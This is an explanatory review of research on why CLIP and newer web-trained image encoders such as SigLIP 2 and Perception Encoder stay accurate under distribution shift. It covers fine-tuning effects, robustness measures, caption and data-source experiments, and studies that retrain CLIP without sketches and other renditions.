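A rough estimate suggests that Perception Encoder is much more accurate than CLIP, released in 2021, on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but has gained little effective robustness relative to it. The estimate assumes a trend of slope 1 on the logit scale through CLIP's scores. CLIP's odds of a correct answer on ImageNetV2 were 0.73 times its odds on ImageNet. Applying that factor to Perception Encoder's 85.4% on ImageNet gives a prediction of 81.1% on ImageNetV2, slightly above its actual score. The same method gives a prediction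 of 73.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, about three points below its actual score.

Model size also matters. The smallest Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion image-caption pairs, over 13 times as many as CLIP, and then trained further on the outputs of the largest Perception Encoder. It beats the best 2021 CLIP model by 2.2 points on ImageNet, but scores 14.7 points lower on ImageNet-A and no higher on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R. Its image encoder has only about 90 million parameters. It also takes smaller images as input than that CLIP model, which may lower its score on ImageNet-A's more awkward photographs.

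Much recent research still starts from small CLIP models, so its results understate what the best available encoders can do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested more than 20 methods that adjust a model's predictions during use, without labels. Their zero-shot CLIP model averaged 57.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and the best method raised this to 63.0%. The smallest Perception Encoder, which is similar in size, averages 72.2% zero-shot on the same four sets. Replacing the encoder therefore improves accuracy by more than twice as much as the best adaptation method. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A simple classifier trained on a larger Perception Encoder's features, with 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, averaged 82.8% on four shifted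 sets, while the best reported method built on CLIP reached 61.6%.

Synthetically corrupted images remain much harder for the small CLIP model to classify. Huang and colleagues measured 66.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 25.5% on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version. The best adaptation method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to only 30.9%.

### What training on ImageNet does to the gain

Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven natural shifts fell slightly. OpenAI's announcement compared training on a benchmark to studying only the questions from past exams. The result fits that analogy, but Radford and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently explain it.

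The same appears to happen to the 2025 encoders. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image encoder trained without captions, also gives results for linear classifiers trained on ImageNet with features from SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Subtracting each encoder's zero-shot score from its linear-classifier score gives the change in percentage points.

| Test set | CLIP (2021) | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
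|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 | −9.4 | −8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 | −4.4 | −4.3 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 | −5.9 | −3.6 |

The last two columns combine results from two teams, which may have used different image sizes and handled ObjectNet's classes differently, so the exact numbers are less reliable than CLIP's. But all three encoders improve on ImageNet and its near copy, ImageNetV2, and get worse on every other dataset.

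Fine-tuning the whole network also lowers accuracy under distribution shift. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), fine-tuning raised a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 66% to 76% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 54% to 48%. The model had been pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. A stronger model, pretrained on another web collection called DataComp, fell from 76% to 71% under shift.

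Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tracked this decline during fine-tuning in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). Models pretrained on larger datasets rose above the baseline trend partway through fine-tuning, then returned to it as training converged. CLIP's few-shot results are consistent with this. A classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 labelled images per class matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but did worse under distribution shift, and its lead over ordinary models shrank as the number of labels grew.

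One remedy is to go only part of the way. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced a method called WiSE-FT in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021). It averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the original zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Any value in between gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than either. Compared with earlier methods, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five shifted ImageNet tests and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Its success is somewhat surprising because averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one, but these two networks are related, since fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights.

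Averaging also helps when the original model stays frozen and only small added layers, called adapters, are trained. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, trained several adapters with randomly chosen settings and averaged their outputs. The combination was more accurate and more robust to shift than any single adapter. The adapters can also be merged into one with a larger hidden layer.

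Other methods add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the new model close to the old one. They differ in what they keep close, which may be the weights, the internal features or the class scores. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, found that these penalties preserve robustness in some CLIP architectures but not in others. Their alternative compares the two models' predictions on artificially altered training images, which stand in for shifted data:

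R = (1/N) · Σ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|²

where f₀ is the pretrained model, f is the model during fine-tuning, and x̃ᵢ is the altered version of image i. A second penalty discourages f from changing its prediction when an image is altered. In tests on four CLIP architectures, this method beat plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and also beat the pretrained model under shift. If that holds up, the trade-off between the two is a product of how people fine-tune and not a necessary cost. However, the shifted tests were again variants of ImageNet, and the models were of CLIP's generation, with more room to improve than the 2025 encoders.

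### Whether ImageNet is the right reference for a web-trained model

The baseline trend is a fair standard for ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on data from the web, so ImageNet is somewhat out of distribution for it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch can make a model look more robust than it is. The model's ImageNet score is lower than it would be with ImageNet training, so the trend predicts a low score under shift, and the actual score looks high by comparison.

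To demonstrate the problem, they compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models. They then built a second reference test from YFCC images, using the captions to assign labels. When they plotted the same ImageNetV2 scores against accuracy on this test, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. The models were the same in both plots, so at least one of the two rankings must be an artefact of the reference test.

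Their correction uses both reference tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test drawn from the web collection, the predicted accuracy under shift is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b),

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy and regression supplies the constants w₁, w₂ and b. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of ImageNet, varying amounts of web data, and mixtures of the two.

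The table shows how this affected the results for 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION. R² measures how well the line or plane fits all 107 models in the comparison.

| Shifted test | Effective robustness, ImageNet only (points) | Effective robustness, both references (points) | R², ImageNet only | R², both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
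| ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The average gain fell from 5.96 points to zero, partly because the LAION models were among those used to fit the plane. Larger public CLIP models that were not used in the fit provide a fairer test. Those pretrained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points when measured against ImageNet alone, but only 1.3 points with both references. On ImageNet-R, the figure fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points, and on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet it fell slightly below zero. Models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT kept a larger share of their gain, 4.7 of 8.3 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what the training distribution of a weight-averaged model is.

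CLIP still recognises far more sketches than ResNet-101 and is the better choice for classifying them. But the correction casts doubt on the idea that CLIP is unusually good at handling data unlike its training data. Its accuracy on these shifted tests is about what one would expect from its accuracy on web images.

The correction may also remove too much. LAION comes from the open web, which contains many drawings, so a reference test built from LAION probably includes some. Controlling for accuracy on that test would then partly control for the ability to recognise drawings, which is what ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted tests, but they acknowledge that the shifted tests may be less of a shift for web-trained models than for ordinary ones. The method also requires a test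 set from each model's training source, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it directly to the original CLIP, whose training data are private.

### Why released models cannot reveal the cause

CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same ImageNet score but differ in almost everything else, including training data, labels and architecture. Radford and colleagues themselves noted that the size and variety of the data, or the use of captions, could account for the result.

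The newer encoders also differ in several ways at once, so comparing their scores can't show which differences mattered. SigLIP 2 was trained on 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages, and its training also includes writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images. The largest Perception Encoder uses CLIP's simpler matching task, with 5.4 billion image-caption pairs and 22 million captioned videos, and its image encoder is nearly twice as large as SigLIP 2's. Their averages over the six tests differ by only 0.4 points.

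Even web-trained models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ in accuracy under distribution shift. In a comparison by Tschannen and colleagues, a CLIP-style model called DFN scored 82.2% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ObjectNet, while a SigLIP 2 model of similar size scored 82.5% and 83.0%. DFN's developers chose its web images with a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other datasets. Like fine-tuning, this filtering may raise the ImageNet score more than scores on other test sets, but the two models also differ in their training tasks and data sources.

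*DINOv3* reports results for an encoder trained without captions. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the encoder scored 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, within about a point of Perception Encoder under the same procedure. Captions are therefore not necessary for scores at this level. But the DINOv3 encoder has 7 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Perception Encoder, so its size could be compensating for the lack of captions.

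In a more controlled comparison, Bolya and colleagues kept the training budget and a set of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs fixed while changing the training recipe one step at a time. Five of the changes, including larger batches and a higher final image resolution, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 points on the average of the six tests. They took this to mean that better training techniques can improve robustness without new data. However, scores on harder tests such as ImageNet-A normally rise faster than ImageNet scores, so the larger rise in the average could simply follow that trend.

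## Controlled training experiments: data, quantity or method

To find out what made CLIP robust, researchers have to train their own models and change one factor at a time. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the distribution they come from, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions. They concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness.

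### Testing the five possible causes

Isolating the effect of captions requires images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of the dataset lists their web addresses. Fang and colleagues filtered 14.2 million addresses down to Flickr images in the 1,000 standard classes and retrieved each image's original title, description and tags. They then removed profane text and images outside the standard training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 captioned images, a little over a third of the standard training set. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

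Fang and colleagues then trained the same kind of image encoder on these images in two ways: with captions and CLIP's loss, and as an ordinary classifier with labels. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the caption-trained model 31.5%, so directly comparing their scores on shifted data would be unfair. Classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images are closer to the caption-trained model in ImageNet accuracy.

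| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Caption-trained, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, the caption-trained model barely beats the weaker classifier, and on sketches it does worse than both. But on ObjectNet it beats even the more accurate classifier, by 1.2 points. Overall, OpenAI's CLIP is far more robust than either kind of model, and the two follow roughly the same trend. These models are weak, however, and with scores below 5% on sketches, a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

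Fang and colleagues tested whether captions help only in a training set as large as CLIP's. They started training from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% with the text encoder frozen, but effective robustness did not improve.

Fang and colleagues next used YFCC-15M, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness, and tried to reproduce that robustness without a language model. They began with an image encoder trained by SimCLR, which ignores captions and learns to match two altered versions of the same image. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, so an image whose caption mentioned a church was labelled "church". They discarded images whose captions named no class or more than one. This left 1.7 million labelled images, 11% of the total, on which they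 fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Its labels still came from captions, so the experiment does not remove language entirely, but a simple word search replaced CLIP's trained text encoder. Fang and colleagues think captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled by hand.

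They ran over a hundred prompt tests on a trained CLIP model, varying the class names, the number of templates and the wording, and sometimes surrounding the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, so the increase comes from the loophole in the measure and is not a real gain.

Three other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet images alone, showed little or no effective robustness. These methods compare images with images, whereas CLIP compares images with text. A closer test of CLIP's loss replaced each caption in ImageNet-Captions with a template that only names the class. The resulting model scored 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the classifier's 48.7%, but it was less accurate on ImageNet-R (17.4% against 21.5%) and on sketches (7.5% against 10.8%). The loss therefore does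 not produce robustness by itself. One unexplained result is that masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, were more robust than the contrastive methods after training on ImageNet, though still much less robust than CLIP.

The evidence against training-set size as the source of CLIP's robustness was initially the weakest, because Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with reduced training sets, all far smaller than CLIP's. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues partly filled this gap in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million web images and found no significant change in the zero-shot trend on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch.

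The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Models trained on YFCC have more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, regardless of training method. But this comparison involves only two image sources, and Shi and colleagues showed that their ranking can reverse when YFCC replaces ImageNet as the reference test. Fang and colleagues also call the better distribution more "diverse" without measuring diversity. Their comparisons of methods are more reliable because each one uses models trained on the same image collection.

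### How captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that captions and the contrastive loss do matter, and describe two ways they could make a model more robust. One of them can be seen in a dataset where nearly every photo of a cow shows grass. An ordinary classifier tends to learn the grass, because grass varies much less than cows do. CLIP's loss also separates a photo of one cow from captions describing other cows, so the model has to learn how cows differ, which gives the cow's own features more weight.

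Xue and colleagues prove this for simplified linear models. Let c measure how cow-like the animal is and b how grassy the background is. For cows, c follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance σ², and b is close to 1 on grass and −1 elsewhere. For the other class, the mean of c is −1. After contrastive training with detailed captions, the model answers "cow" when this score is positive:

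score ≈ (1 + σ²)·c + (2p − 1)·b

Here p is the share of training images in which the background matches the class. With σ² = 1 and p close to 1, the weights are 2 for the animal and 1 for the background. A cow away from grass scores 2c − 1, which is positive when c exceeds 0.5, as it does 69% of the time. A cow on grass scores 2c + 1, which is positive 93% of the time. If the two backgrounds are equally common in the real world, accuracy is about 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images would classify at most two thirds of all images correctly, and at most one third of those with a misleading background.

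The other mechanism works across classes. Photos of trees mostly show green leaves, but a photo of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If the caption mentions those trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A classifier that receives only the label "wolf" gets no training signal about the trees.

Both mechanisms require detailed captions. In the theory, a caption that only names the class gives no advantage over a label, which agrees with the template experiment. This may also explain why Flickr text improved robustness so little in ImageNet-Captions. For example, one photo of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", which gives almost no information about how the chair looks. The results of Fang and colleagues therefore do not rule out a benefit from more detailed captions.

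The supporting experiments on real images are small. In most of them, Xue and colleagues trained only a three-layer network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. Models trained with CLIP's loss had greater effective robustness (robustness relative to standard accuracy) than classifiers, and replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. But the CLIP-loss models' standard accuracy was lower than the classifiers' and their accuracy under shift was about the same, so they were not clearly more useful.

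More recent comparisons on shared data have not found a large robustness benefit from captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses images alone, on the same 10 million web images with the same architecture. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, compared with 66.4% and 53.5% for DINO. CLIP was 20.6 points better at telling car models apart, though, and a language model connected to its encoder was better at answering questions about text in images. However, the study did not test sketches or other large changes of style, and fitting a classifier on ImageNet labels tends to reduce CLIP's robustness.

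Carefully chosen images can also make up for a lack of captions and a smaller training set. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on 2.4 million images roughly matched a CLIP model trained on 400 million, in both standard accuracy and average accuracy under shift. The task had only 100 classes, and the training set combined labelled photographs with web images selected for those classes. A developer who knows the classes in advance may therefore need far fewer images, but the resulting model would lack CLIP's ability to classify images into almost any named category.

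### Whether architecture can outweigh data

In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced both of CLIP's transformer encoders with Mamba networks, which process an input in sequence and keep a running memory instead of comparing every part with every other part. They trained this model and several transformer versions on the same 12 million captioned images. On the ImageNet-O test, their best model scored 49.8%, while a standard CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a set 167 times larger, scored 42.3%. Shabtay and colleagues call this direct evidence that architecture can outweigh data scale for robustness.

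ImageNet-O is a poor test of that claim. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues created it alongside ImageNet-A, using images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to test whether a classifier becomes less confident when none of its classes fits. The other shifted tests measure whether a model can recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, but top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-O does not. Accuracy on ImageNet-O also seems to depend little on data scale. The best transformer trained on the 12 million images scored 40.1%, about two points below the model trained on LAION-2B.

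The other test sets give a different result. The table compares the Mamba model that did best on ImageNet-O with the strongest transformer, RoPE-ViT.

| Test set | Mamba model | RoPE-ViT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 40.7% | +2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0% | 34.4% | +2.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0% | 27.4% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6% | 16.3% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6% | 47.8% | −1.2 |
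| ImageNet-O | 49.8% | 40.1% | +9.7 |

Without ImageNet-O, the two models' averages under shift are almost identical, at 31.6% and 31.5%. The Mamba model is more accurate on ImageNet, so the baseline trend predicts a higher average for it, and its effective robustness is therefore probably no better than the transformer's. Both image encoders also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the 12 million images were not their only training data. The new architecture has other advantages, such as using less memory on large images, but these results don't show that it can replace varied data.

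### Why adding a web source can dilute robustness

If the training distribution matters most, combining web sources might improve robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on each source separately and compared the models' robustness trends.

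No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. This is plausible because Shutterstock has many drawings and the Reddit collection is mostly photographs. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same trend, so equal scores on that test, such as those of CLIP and DINO in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, are weak evidence that two models would be equally robust on other tests.

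Mixing data sources did not combine their strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the trend fell between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million available images gave nearly the same trend. Changing the proportions shifted the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's. Models trained on an equal mixture of all six sources were less robust on each test than models trained on the best single source for that test.

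They explain this with a simple model in which two classes differ along some direction in the space of image features. Let θ be that direction in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ the directions in the standard and shifted tests. If the two tests are equally noisy, the trend on the probit scale has slope

slope = cos(θ₂, θ) / cos(θ₁, θ),

where cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A slope of 1 means that the shift costs no accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard test's direction is at 0° and the shifted test's is at 60°. A source at 30° is equally close to both and has a slope of 1. A source at 0° matches only the standard test and has a slope of 0.5. Mixing the two in equal amounts gives a direction of 15° and a slope of about 0.73. Images from the less suitable source pull the model away from the direction that the shifted test needs.

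This dilution affects a model's accuracy under shift relative to its standard accuracy. A larger mixture can still be more accurate on both tests, because more images move a model up its trend. Someone who cares only about accuracy under shift might reasonably accept a lower trend in exchange for more data. The best source also depends on the shift, so a developer who doesn't know which shifts to expect cannot choose it. A mixture at least avoids relying entirely on the worst source.

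### When quantity matters

Ramanujan and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that quantity matters most and diversity hardly matters. In their main experiments, they pretrained ordinary classifiers on selected images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs from iWildCam, and tested them on photographs from new cameras. ImageNet pretraining raises the trend on this task, so they varied the pretraining data to see what produced the gain.

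Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, already gave a clear improvement. More images raised the trend further. Several kinds of variety made no difference when the number of images stayed fixed:

- With 60,000 images, spreading them over four times as many classes was no better than having four times as many images per class. The same held with 300,000 images.
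- Drawing each broad class, such as "bird", from 12 narrower classes was no better than drawing it from 4.
- Pretraining on animals was no better than pretraining on objects, although the final task contains only animals.

Some properties of the data did matter. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 17 broad ones lowered robustness, and so did replacing photographs with computer-generated fractals. But pretraining on fractals, or with only five broad labels, was still better than no pretraining. Realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images and slightly less well at 1.2 million.

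The benefit of quantity also appears to level off. Going from a few thousand pretraining images to roughly the size of ImageNet raised the trend, but hundreds of times more data did not raise it further. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million images and then fine-tuned on iWildCam fell on the same trend as networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the zero-shot experiments, going from 10 to 100 million images also left the trend unchanged.

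Fine-tuning explains part of the remaining difference. In a zero-shot test, a model's knowledge of sketches has to come from pretraining. In the iWildCam experiments, every model is fine-tuned on the same wildlife photographs, so pretraining affects the results only through the features that remain afterward. The type of shift also differs, because images from a new camera are still photographs, with no new visual style.

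These results may not extend to other fine-tuned tasks. Ramanujan and colleagues also used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, training on one style and testing on another. For most pairs of styles, ImageNet pretraining did not change the trend. It helped models fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but the pattern differed from the one on iWildCam. Pretraining on 25,000 images worked about as well as on 150,000, and merging the labels into 232 classes removed the benefit almost completely.

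### Which kind of diversity helps

"Diversity" means something different in each of these studies. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of websites the training data came from, and Ramanujan and colleagues mainly varied the classes within a collection of photographs. Neither study directly tested whether adding new visual styles helps a model recognise a style it has not seen.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on mostly photographic collections to which they added images in selected DomainNet styles, keeping the total number of images comparable. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

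| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no DomainNet sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches, including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data closed a little over 40% of the accuracy gap between the model trained on photographs and the one trained on sketches of the tested classes. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. Even models trained on all the other styles did poorly on Quickdraw, a set of very crude drawings. The benefit therefore depends on what the added styles have in common with the test images.

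Adding sketches of only some classes could even reduce accuracy. When training included sketches of other DomainNet classes but not the tested ones, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes that appeared as sketches in training. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

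Ordinary classifiers also became more robust when Kempf and colleagues added styles to the training data, although CLIP stayed ahead of them. This supports a limited version of the claim that robustness comes from diverse data rather than the training method. For models used zero-shot, robustness to a change of style depends mainly on whether the training images cover related styles with suitable classes. Training method matters less, as does the number of images once there are about ten million. The evidence does not support the broader claim that more websites, more classes or more varied photographs will make any model robust.

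Even in the favourable version, training on related styles raised accuracy on sketches to only 30.1%, and training directly on sketches of the tested classes added another 14.2 points. CLIP's high score on ImageNet-Sketch could therefore come as much from drawings in its training data as from generalisation from other styles.

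## Experiments that remove the test's style from the training data

A web-trained model that recognises a pencil sketch of a banana may have learned the shape of bananas well enough to recognise them without colour and texture, or it may have trained on thousands of sketched bananas. Earlier experiments traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, which fits either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers have removed sketches, paintings and cartoons from the training data and retrained CLIP.

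Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. With sample contamination, the training data contains the test images themselves or near copies of them. With domain contamination, it contains the style or type of data that the test was meant to hold out. A training set with a million charcoal drawings, none of them from ImageNet-Sketch, has no sample contamination for that test but heavy domain contamination. The duplicate search by Radford and colleagues addressed only sample contamination.

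### Pruning LAION to match ImageNet

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first looked for near copies of test images in the training data. They found that LAION-400M, the 400-million-image version of LAION, has near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Even if CLIP classified all of those sketches correctly, they could account for at most 3.1 points of its 35-point lead over an ordinary network.

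Training images that resemble the test images could matter more. The team measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their vectors in a CLIP model, so a similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when their closest match in LAION had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% when the match was nearly exact. This correlation doesn't establish that close matches improve accuracy, since a sketch with many close matches may just be typical and easy to classify.

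They therefore removed the close matches and retrained the model. For each test image t, they found its most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit. They then deleted every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z.

For example, if the closest ImageNet match to a sketched banana has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 is removed. The pruned dataset then contains nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet does. The team started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images.

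| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning CLIP's training data against ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The pruned model still scored 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images similar to the test images contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main reason for it.

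Pruning removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test's sketches of dogs, but it left many other sketches in the training set, so the researchers limited their claims. Removing the whole style would have required a classifier that could recognise any sketch, and they were unsure how it should classify borderline images, such as a photograph of an arm with a drawing tattooed on it.

Kempf and colleagues later suggested that the pruned model could have combined what it learned from photos of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things. In their own experiments, this failed on Quickdraw. A model trained on doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on doodles of those classes and 1.7% on doodles of the rest. A model that has learned a style and an object separately therefore can't always recognise the object in that style.

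### Training CLIP without renditions

Largely the same team then built the classifier the pruning study had lacked. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted images by texture. Images that keep fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as most drawings and paintings, counted as renditions. Collages and other mixed cases went into an ambiguous class, as did tattoos with a clearly visible hand or back.

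One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time. The team used 13,000 of the images to train one classifier for natural images and another for renditions. They set the thresholds for 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted belonged to its class. At these strict thresholds, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the rendition classifier accepted 35% of the renditions.

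The team could accept that loss because it had 200 million images to choose from. The classifiers extracted 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), and left out the remaining 64% of the collection. The team also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, because some images don't fit the style their test set is named for. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, only 859 were clear renditions and 22 were natural images.

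The team trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and, for comparison, on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. They also trained models on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set (57 million images) | Share of renditions | Photographic tests | Rendition tests |
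|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | About 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. On most of the individual rendition tests, it was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on the random sample. On photographic tests, it did as well as that model or slightly better.

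The results on photographs rule out general damage to the training set as the explanation for the drop. If filtering had caused such damage, for instance by discarding the images with the best captions, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too. Relative to its ImageNet accuracy, the model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. CLIP's advantage on those tests therefore doesn't depend on having seen drawings. It could still depend on having seen similar photographs, since web photographs presumably include plenty of odd angles and cluttered rooms, and the filtering did not remove those.

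The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which LAION-Natural lacks, so renditions were not the only difference between the two training sets. The mixtures largely rule out ambiguous images as the explanation, because they contain no images that the classifiers called ambiguous, and adding renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. However, the team did not control which objects appear in each set. If some objects are common in clip art but rare in photographs, adding renditions would teach the model new objects as well as a new style.

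Results from the new classifiers also explain most of the apparent conflict with the 2023 pruning study. Before pruning, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consisted of renditions. After pruning against six tests, the figure was still at least 6.4%. Pruning had therefore removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the classifiers could identify with confidence, leaving millions in the training data.

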